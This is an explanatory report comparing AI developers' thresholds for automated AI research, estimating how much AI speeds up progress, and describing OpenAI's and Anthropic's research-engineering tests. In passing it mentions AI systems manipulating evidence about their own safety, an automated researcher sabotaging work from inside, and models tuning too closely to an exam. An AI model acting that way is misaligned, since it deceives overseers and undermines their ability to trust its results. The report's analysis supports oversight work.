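Anthropic's threshold of fitting two years of progress into one could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, which generally speeds up AI progress much less. After readers pointed out the ambiguity, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that the threshold refers to capabilities and set out two conditions, either of which is enough to meet it.

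The replacement condition is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The condition brought back the idea of replacing people about five weeks after Anthropic dropped its entry-level researcher threshold, but on a much larger scale. A model that could do the work of every engineer and all but a handful of scientists would not meet it. The cost limit allows a model to cost somewhat more than the staff but excludes one that would be too expensive to use.

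The acceleration condition has two parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI. Second, it must be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, rather than from extra staff, chips or general productivity, so that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration. This second requirement corrects the flaw in the 1,000-fold test, which did not depend on the cause of the growth.

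Anthropic described the revision as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, although the policy's own changelog mentions "some substantive changes". The new baseline is surely one of them. Progress from 2018 to 2024 is on record, though people disagree about how to measure it, whereas nobody can observe how fast AI would be improving today without AI's help.

That baseline soon caused a problem. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research. Good ideas then become harder to find, so people working alone would manage only 5 points a year, but with help from AI they still manage 10. Under the wording of version 3.1, this could count as a dramatic acceleration because progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, even though it is no faster than before.

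In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy added a second baseline, the fastest progress the company had seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Progress must now be double both baselines. If an index once rose by 10 points a year but had slowed to 5, it would now have to rise by 20 points a year to meet the threshold, instead of 10. Anthropic also changed the wording from saying that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration to saying that it "seems likely to". Both changes make the threshold harder to reach.

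Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown, the most likely outcome may be continued steady progress. This argument is good if the worry is a runaway loop, but weaker if the worry is oversight. In the example, half of the company's progress would depend on AI, and its staff might understand less of the research, but the acceleration condition would not be met. The replacement condition would be met only once models could substitute for everyone.

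Version 3.4 also shares a difficulty with OpenAI's 2024 baseline. The period in which AI contributed little to AI research is getting further in the past, and "significant" is undefined. People who disagree about whether AI coding tools were already making a significant difference in 2025 will choose different historical periods and may get different answers. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

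### What crossing now obliges Anthropic to do

Anthropic presents the measures it lists beside this threshold as an overview of commitments made elsewhere. Many come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets and "not hard commitments". Anthropic plans to run ambitious "moonshot" security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, and assess its models' alignment systematically, including by testing its own auditing methods. It also plans to become better than outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its safeguards, and to publish the results of all this work, subject to outside review.

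Anthropic is doing this work without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. It had launched the security projects by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on finding ways round its safeguards on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with its bounty programme covering biological weapons. Completing measures early is safer than waiting for a model to cross the threshold, but it means that crossing it changes little about these measures.

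Crossing the threshold changes two things, starting with outside scrutiny. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses this threshold) and its public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their findings. They can criticise a decision to go ahead but cannot block it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make that decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees parts of the policy, must also approve it if the case for continuing relies heavily on the risk that other developers create anyway.

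The other change concerns delay, and here Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors:

| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
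| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A close race in which some competitors are careless, or their safety is unknown | No obligation to delay |

The last row is the most important because it looks most like the present industry. Several companies release leading models within weeks of one another, and none can easily verify what the others do in private. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it doesn't promise to. AI R&D-5, by contrast, came with a minimum security standard that applied regardless of what competitors did, apart from the exception for reckless rivals.

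Anthropic still recommends a similar standard for any developer at this threshold. It says the developer's security should be roughly at level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute, which means withstanding the ordinary operations of the most capable states. The developer's controls should also apply to its chief executive. And because AI systems might by then be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, the developer should consider carefully whether they have manipulated that evidence.

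Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the threshold's wording is "observe or expect". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

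If the threshold is met only because future models are expected to cross it, no current report requires an external review, because that requirement applies to reports covering a model above the threshold. The commitments on delay are broader, since one of them also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". METR has nevertheless already reviewed part of the August report.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

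Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and has two for AI research. Under its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at about the same all-inclusive cost.

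The acceleration level is met only after the acceleration has happened, so it gives less warning than Anthropic's threshold, which can be met when the effect is only expected. The automation level is forward-looking because it depends only on what a model can do, but "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean that the model could take over the work of at least one team, or of every team. Some teams have far more routine work than others, so a model might meet the first reading years before the second.

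In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends security at about RAND's level 3 for the acceleration level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. For the automation level, it recommends RAND's level 4 and adds that the whole field would need to adopt it. For deployment, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It extended this requirement to large-scale use inside the company for advanced AI research capabilities. OpenAI has no equivalent requirement for internal use at its High level.

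Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps the two levels and merges the framework's sections on AI research and misalignment. Merging them makes sense if Anthropic was right in 2025 that the main danger from an automated researcher is sabotage from inside. Anthropic, however, now has separate thresholds for the two. A combined section makes it harder for a developer to declare a model a capable researcher without also asking what it might do with its access, but separate thresholds allow the developer to start worrying about sabotage while the model is still a poor researcher.

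### Other developers

Amazon's framework of February 2025 sets its threshold at a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that would pose severe risks. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, comes closest among these companies' frameworks to including multi-day reliability in a threshold. It places AI research under "advanced autonomy", where a model can count as high-risk if it completes a range of general tasks that would take a person several days and recovers from complicated errors.

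Meta's framework of February 2025 had thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for AI research. xAI's framework of August 2025 had no threshold for AI research either. It covered misuse and loss of control, and measured the risk of losing control partly by how often a model lies. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories must consider, but lets them set their own thresholds.

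### Which threshold would a model reach first?

The table below compares the thresholds, including the two that Anthropic has retired. The Google DeepMind entries follow the September 2025 wording.

| Threshold | Whose work | Replacement or acceleration | Baseline | Cost condition | Measurable trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career research engineer, assisting each researcher | Neither: added help | 2024 | None | None | Tight security |
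| OpenAI, Critical | A research scientist, at a superhuman level | Either | 2024, for acceleration | None | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time, for several months | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (retired) | An entry-level, remote-only researcher | Replacement | None | None | None | ASL-3 security and a case on misalignment |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (retired) | Nobody in particular | Acceleration | Early 2018 to early 2024 | None | About 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a case on misalignment |
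| Anthropic 3.4, replacement | All its research scientists and engineers | Replacement | None | Within a factor of 5 | None | External review of heavily redacted reports; delay in some competitive situations |
| Anthropic 3.4, acceleration | Nobody in particular | Acceleration | Progress without AI, both estimated and observed | None | Twice the rate of progress, on no named measure | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Nobody in particular | Acceleration | Historical rates | None | A substantial speed-up | RAND level 3 security; safety case |
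| Google DeepMind, automation | Any Google team working on improving AI | Replacement | None | About the same, all-inclusive | None | RAND level 4 security; safety case |
| Amazon | Human researchers on frontier models | Replacement | None | None | None | No deployment without suitable safeguards |

A steadily improving model would probably reach OpenAI's High threshold or Anthropic's old AI R&D-4 threshold before any other in the table, but it is unclear from their wording which would come first. High requires matching a more senior person's contribution, while AI R&D-4 requires doing a junior person's whole job. A fast, erratic model running in hundreds of supervised copies could reach High first. A slow, dependable model could reach AI R&D-4 first, because it would never need a person to step in but would contribute too little to match a strong engineer. Today's agents are closer to the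 fast, erratic kind, so High seems more likely to come first.

A doubling of the pace of progress should come next. If "substantially" means less than double, Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires a smaller change. Anthropic could still declare its own threshold met sooner, because it can act on a forecast, while Google DeepMind's wording requires the acceleration to have already happened.

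The pace of AI progress will probably double before models can replace a company's whole research staff. People and models working together could double the pace while people still did the parts that models do badly, but Anthropic's replacement condition requires models to do every part. The order could reverse if a chip shortage limits experiments, because a company might then be able to replace all its researchers and still progress less than twice as fast. Anthropic's policy covers this possibility by making either condition sufficient.

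OpenAI's fivefold acceleration looks like the last speed threshold to be reached, and it must also last for several months. It could come before Anthropic's doubling only if Anthropic's baseline pace had risen to more than 2.5 times the 2024 level, because twice 2.5 is five. More chips and staff could raise that baseline somewhat, but such a large increase seems unlikely without much help from AI. OpenAI's other sign of Critical, a superhuman research scientist, is hard to place in this order because OpenAI does not define "superhuman". It might come before any doubling on the weakest reading of the word, but would come after Anthropic's replacement condition on the strongest.

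Even if two companies worded their thresholds identically, they might not reach them at the same time. OpenAI refers to its own researchers, Anthropic to its own scientists and engineers, and Google DeepMind to teams at Google. These groups differ in skill, how they divide up work and how much computing power each person has, so the same model could fully substitute for the staff of one company but be a useful assistant at another.

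## From an extra assistant to faster progress: the arithmetic

To compare OpenAI's High threshold with Anthropic's acceleration condition, a judge has to work out how much research labour is gained from time saved on tasks, how much that labour improves algorithms, and how much better algorithms improve models' capabilities. Some of the gain is lost at each step. On the rough assumptions used below, giving every researcher an assistant would make AI capability grow about 14 to 20% faster, far short of twice as fast.

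### The work that stays slow

Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, and a model makes five of those days' work go ten times faster. Those five days shrink to half a day, the other five don't change, and the project takes 5.5 days, so it is 1.8 times as fast as before. In general, if f is the share of the original time that the model speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, the project takes (1 − f) + f/s of its original time. The overall speed-up is the inverse of that:

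speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Programmers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run with extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents. The slow part there is whatever is new about a task, because a person still has to think it through.

If f rises to 0.8 while s stays at 10, the speed-up is 3.6. Raising s has diminishing returns, because even a model that did its share instantly could not push the speed-up beyond 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when f is 0.5 and 5 when f is 0.8. A fivefold speed-up, the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, therefore requires f to exceed 0.8. If the model is ten times faster, f has to be about 0.89.

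The engineer who found the restart bug spent very little of her week typing code. If typing took 10% of her time, a model that wrote code instantly would have made her work only 1.11 times as fast. A slower model that could also watch the runs and plan the ablations would have helped her far more.

Time spent supervising the model also counts as slow work. With f at 0.8 and s at 10, the ten-day project takes 2.8 days. If the researcher needs another day to check and correct the model's work, the project takes 3.8 days and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6. An agent half as fast that needed no checking would give a slightly larger speed-up of 2.8. This is one reason dependable work matters so much for the High threshold.

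The formula assumes that a project's steps happen one after another, but in real projects some steps run in parallel. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, uses the formula to show that making 20% of the work 20 times faster yields an overall speed-up of only 1.235. But it also warns that the time a project takes depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Speeding up a step outside that chain doesn't shorten the project. To estimate the real speed-up, a judge needs to know when each step started and what it was waiting for, which a total of hours saved doesn't show.

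People also change what they do when part of their work becomes faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged roughly eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who has used Anthropic's code output to estimate researchers' uplift, points out that faster coding could raise code output only so far if every project still needed the same mix of coding and other work. If other work originally took half of people's time, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise suggests that the mix has changed, and that people now write code that wasn't worth the effort before. One reader replied to Kwa that faster coding let people test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. Lines of code are therefore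 a poor measure of how much research has sped up.

### More researchers, the same chips

The bottleneck formula describes one project. For a whole company, a simple assumption is that, with computing power fixed, the pace of algorithmic improvement is proportional to research labour raised to the power a. The exponent a is less than 1 because extra researchers have to share the same chips for their experiments and sometimes duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this duplication as "stepping on toes".

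If a is 0.4, doubling the labour multiplies the pace by 2^0.4, or 1.32. To double the pace, the company needs about 5.7 times the labour (2^(1/0.4)), and to increase it fivefold, about 56 times.

The 0.4 is only an illustration, but published figures lie on either side of it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on research computing. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of the spending equals its exponent in the production of research effort. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an exponent on labour of about 0.33. This is a rough guide at best, because that cost includes final training runs as well as research.

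| Value of a | Where it comes from | Pace after doubling labour | Labour needed for twice the pace | Labour needed for five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Pay as a share of training cost | 1.26 times | 8 times | 125 times |
| 0.4 | Illustration | 1.32 times | 5.7 times | 56 times |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt's model | 1.46 times | 3.5 times | 19 times |

Giving every researcher an engineer as an assistant would at most double research labour, and only if each engineer contributed as much as a researcher. So a model at OpenAI's High threshold might make algorithms improve 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

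Capability growth speeds up less than algorithmic progress does, because it also depends on growth in training compute, which agents don't speed up. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, while training compute grows four- to fivefold. Because the two multiply, algorithms account for a little over 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve 1.32 times as fast and training compute grows as before, capability grows only about 1.14 times as fast, or 1.2 times with Greenblatt's exponent. To double the growth of capability, algorithms would have to improve about 3.4 times as fast, which takes roughly 21 times the labour when a is 0.4 and 9 times when it is 0.55. These larger labour figures are the relevant ones for Anthropic's condition, because it refers to capabilities.

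### Can labour replace computing power?

These calculations assume that extra labour always helps, though each addition helps less than the last. Researchers disagree about whether that is true. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A company with plenty of AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips if the two are strong substitutes. If they are strong complements, extra researchers soon achieve nothing because they are waiting for experiments to run.

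*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, reached both answers, using two different models. In the baseline model, labour and computing are strong substitutes. The alternative model accounts for experiments having to grow as the leading AI models grow, and there the elasticity is about zero, which makes labour and computing strong complements. The choice between the two depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. In the restart bug example, a small run was enough once the engineer had the right idea, so thought replaced computing, but a fault that appeared only at full scale would have needed a full-scale run.

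Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence inconclusive. They suggest either an expensive experiment that gives research teams random amounts of labour and computing, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Chan and colleagues describe the same split in the wider literature. Eth and Davidson explore how software progress alone could keep accelerating, while Erdil and Barnett argue that automating AI research alone probably won't accelerate progress. Ho and Whitfill find problems with both the data and the models.

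Forecasters were also divided in 2025. In a METR pilot study from that August, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the pace of progress would triple by 2029, while superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave 8%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These forecasts are now more than a year old, but they show how much expectations of faster progress depend on whether AI systems can do long projects reliably.

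### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Cunningham and fellow economists also study the feedback loop behind recursive self-improvement. They ask when AI capability would keep accelerating even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, capability increases research effort, research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms increase capability. Each of these three links has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. The gains grow with each trip round the loop if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, and shrink and die away if the product is less than 1.

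They use growth rates to estimate how much research effort improves algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and experimental computing, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. To estimate how much better algorithms improve capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so a one-point gain would have to raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065) to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

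Nobody has measured that last link directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift in engineering. More recently, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below 15%. At that rate, one extra point of capability leads to another 0.56 points through better research, then about 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. AI would already be speeding up its own progress, but each round of improvement would be smaller than the one before.

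The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the paper says, and labour is only one input to research, so the true figure for the period could be well below 9%. But an average over more than a year would hide any recent increase, and newer models seem to add more to research per point than older ones did. The result also depends heavily on the other numbers in the calculation. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is another estimate the paper cites, rather than threefold, the bar falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The finding that feedback is not yet strong enough is therefore a very uncertain best guess.

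An acceleration could also start and then stop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks the low apples on a tree. Some algorithms have little room left for improvement. If a piece of code uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Agents might improve such code very quickly for a few months, while the parts of model training that they can't improve continue at the old pace and increasingly delay the rest.

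Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that there is a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease, that exceeds 1 when improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1 if the speed comes from other sources. The number can also pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, so anyone who waits for an acceleration may recognize the loop late.

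### How Anthropic estimates its acceleration

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch index. It fits one line to the scores over an earlier period and another to those over a later one, and takes the ratio of their slopes as the acceleration. A line through eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that line, but Opus 4.7, which came out later, scored only 1.0 point above it. With so few models, one unusual result can change the later slope a lot, and a model may score above the trend because it is larger, not because research has sped up.

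The answer also depends on which models count, and anyone who counts only released models will notice an acceleration late. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the newsletter thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). After 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put it at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, so the difference doesn't show that research sped up between the two.

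Overall, METR estimates that capabilities on well-specified tasks are growing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae reports two reasons this estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

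Staff surveys provide separate evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them. METR (2026) had already criticised the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation. The bottleneck formula supports this objection, since f needs to be only somewhat above 0.5 for a twofold speed-up.

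A twelvefold uplift is consistent with a doubled pace. With computing fixed and Greenblatt's exponent, 12 times the labour makes algorithms improve 3.9 times as fast. If training computing grows as before, capability then grows about 2.2 times as fast, or 1.7 times if the exponent a is 0.4. This doesn't confirm the twelvefold claim, because a smaller uplift with a larger exponent would fit the doubled pace equally well.

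### Crediting AI with the faster trend

Even a well-measured acceleration can have several causes, including more compute, more staff and better use of both. The usual method is to check whether each of these grew faster than before, then attribute to AI whatever acceleration they don't explain. An input that kept growing at its old rate can't easily explain a faster trend. On this basis, METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers that share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

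Tadepalli objects that training computing is the wrong kind to check. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments, because otherwise their extra ideas will have to wait to be tested. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labour and research computing doubles the pace of software progress, and labour supplies 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. If Anthropic did expand both together, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to about 44%. Tadepalli infers the expansion in research computing from Anthropic's incentive to make it. Experiments are expensive, though, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that they took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with final training runs taking only 10%.

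The share matters because Anthropic's condition compares progress with what it would have been without AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.6. If AI caused only 44% of the increase, it has multiplied the pace by about 1.3. Both multiples are below 2, although the measured pace has almost doubled. That is why Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 could report a clear acceleration but no sustained "AI-attributable 2×" in the company's internal measures.

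However, it isn't clear that the extra computing should reduce AI's share. If Anthropic bought it only because AI had given researchers more experiments worth running, a world without AI would have lacked that computing too, so the higher share is the right one for a comparison with that world. But Anthropic also asks whether a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research rather than more chips, and Tadepalli's division makes more sense for that question. The policy doesn't specify how to treat computing that a company added because of AI.

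The phrase "in line with current trends" has a similar weakness. Anthropic used it in September to describe how much Claude Mythos 5.1 could speed up its research. If earlier models had already made the trend steeper, a new model could be in line with it and still be part of a large acceleration.

Outsiders can't settle most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR had full access, but reports that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

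## Exams and coding tests: what they can rule out

Developers have to judge a new model before their staff have used it much, so OpenAI and Anthropic test its skills. Each test covers a small part of a research engineer's job, such as fixing a known fault. Both companies have used these tests mainly to show that a model falls short of a threshold.

### Why a failure reveals more than a pass

A rule-out test for research engineering works like the eyesight test for airline pilots. Failing the eyesight test disqualifies someone from flying for an airline, but passing it doesn't show that they can land a plane. A rule-out test has to cover something that every good research engineer can do, so that failing it is disqualifying too.

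Suppose that before any testing, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is as good as a mid-career research engineer. Every model that good would pass the test, and so would half of weaker models. If the model fails, the chance drops to zero. If it passes, the chance rises only to 46% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5)).

If weaker models improve until 90% of them pass, the test is saturated, and a pass raises the chance that a model is capable from 30% to just 32%. If half of the weaker models still fail, but a fault in the test makes 40% of the capable models fail too, a failure lowers that chance only from 30% to 26%. Such a fault is worse than saturation, because a judge who doesn't know about it will declare a capable model safe.

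OpenAI explained this logic for cybersecurity in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026). Excelling on its three cybersecurity tests was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. GPT-5.4 met the thresholds on all three, so OpenAI treated it as High without being certain that it was. For self-improvement, OpenAI concluded that the model's scores ruled out High, which it described as equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer". On this wording, the tests only had to show that the model lacked such an engineer's skill.

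### From interview questions to real bugs

The easiest tests that OpenAI ran on its o3 model in April 2025 were 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems based on its job interviews for research engineers. o3 scored almost perfectly on the coding problems, and scores on the multiple-choice questions had hardly changed since o1, a model from 2024. OpenAI pointed out that such questions take about an hour, while real research takes from a month to more than a year. An employer can learn more from these questions about a person than about a model, because people who can answer them have usually also learned the slower parts of the job, while a model may have learned only to answer the questions.

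SWE-bench Verified is a public set of real issues from open-source software, checked by people for fairness. The agent gets the code and a description of the issue, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33% of the problems in August 2024, and the best version of o3 solved 71% in April 2025. OpenAI judged these tasks much simpler than the work of a competent research assistant. By December 2025 it had removed both SWE-bench and the interview questions from its self-improvement suite.

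In a harder test, OpenAI restored an internal codebase to its state before an employee's change, described the change to an agent, and ran hidden tests on the result. o3 reproduced 44% of the changes, and the smaller o4-mini reproduced 39%. The changes are work that OpenAI pays its staff to do, but somebody has worked out what needs changing before the agent starts. In the restart bug example, an equivalent task would start on Wednesday, after the engineer had found the cause, and would cover only the four-line fix. By March 2026, OpenAI was using a similar test called Monorepo-Bench.

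OpenAI built MLE-bench from 75 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given dataset. An agent gets the data, the instructions, a chip for training models and usually 24 hours. It succeeds if its result would have earned at least a bronze medal. In October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 16.9% of the contests. OpenAI later used only 30 of the contests, so a single contest shifts the score by more than three percentage points. Newer models have not always done better. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex scored below the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

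OpenAI-Proof Q&A is the test whose problems most resemble the restart bug. It has 20 problems, such as a strange training metric or a subtle fault in the code, that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. An agent gets the code and the records of the affected runs, and has to explain the cause. GPT-5.2-Codex had the best score as of March 2026, at 8.33%, or fewer than two of the 20 problems. These low scores were probably OpenAI's strongest evidence that its models had not yet reached the level of a mid-career research engineer.

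That evidence had two weaknesses. Each problem had taken a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve, so a good engineer working alone might also fail many of them, and OpenAI gave no score for such an engineer. When OpenAI reviewed the test in mid-2026, it also found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, but it didn't say how many. If half were impossible, the best model solved about 17% of the rest, which is still low. The earlier verdicts were probably right, but by a smaller margin than the published score suggests.

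### The tests OpenAI uses now

OpenAI replaced most of the suite when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026. It dropped OpenAI-Proof Q&A because it contained impossible problems, and Monorepo-Bench because models were close to saturating it. The new suite has five tests, which OpenAI also used for GPT-6 Astra in September.

The most informative one for the High threshold is a debugging test that OpenAI first ran on GPT-5.5 in April, alongside the old suite. It contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which experienced researchers took hours or days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or a badly built training environment without a hint of what to look for. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of the 41 bugs. That is below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, and OpenAI rated Astra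 below High for self-improvement.

OpenAI hasn't published that score, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came. With only 41 bugs, the 95% confidence interval around Astra's result runs from about 63% to 88%. If the mark is 85%, for example, chance alone could explain why Astra fell below it. The engineer in the example also spent half of Monday deciding whether there was a bug at all, but the test includes only bugs that researchers noticed and eventually fixed.

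Three of the other tests give an agent something to improve. In KernelGen 1P, the agent writes kernels for hardware that OpenAI designed. A kernel is a small program that carries out one mathematical operation on a chip. In NanoGPT, the agent speeds up the training of a small language model on a single chip. The score is the percentage of training time saved, so the best human result of 72.38% means training about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. Astra beats Sol on this test, but OpenAI cautions that the task doesn't show that a model could design and carry out a full-scale training run.

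PostTrainBench Lite covers post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. The agent has five hours and one chip to improve a small open model's score on a given exam. The agent scores 0 if the model doesn't improve, 1 if it matches the version post-trained by the model's own developers, and 0.5 if it gets halfway there. Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on this test, but OpenAI found that its models often relied on a narrow set of strategies and sometimes tuned too closely to the exam, which it called a poor research decision.

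The fifth test is a revised MLE-bench with 72 problems, some of them from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI used to score it by medals, but now ranks each agent's solution against a set of strong solutions generated by a system that uses extra computing power. This helps compare models with each other, but it doesn't show how they compare with a human engineer.

| Test | What counts as success | Published scores | Status in September 2026 |
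|---|---|---|---|
| Interview questions | Correct answers and working code | Near-perfect on coding (o3, April 2025) | Dropped |
| SWE-bench Verified | Hidden tests pass | 33% (GPT-4o, August 2024, historical); 71% (o3, April 2025) | Dropped |
| Employees' code changes, later Monorepo-Bench | Hidden tests pass | 44% on the original version (o3, April 2025) | Dropped |
| MLE-bench | At least a bronze medal | 16.9% (o1-preview, October 2024, historical) | Replaced by a revised version |
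| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Correct explanation of the cause | 8.33% (GPT-5.2-Codex, best as of March 2026) | Dropped |
| Research debugging | Finding and fixing the bug | 78.05% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | In use |

The rise from 8.33% to 78.05% doesn't measure progress, since the two debugging tests contain different problems and one included impossible ones.

### Anthropic's pass marks in human hours

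In most tasks in Anthropic's suite, the model has to improve a numerical score. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the tasks included speeding up kernels, forecasting from time series, training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and speeding up the code that trains a small language model. Anthropic set the pass marks by estimating how long a skilled person would need to reach a given result. On the kernel task, it equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. On the training-code task, it estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

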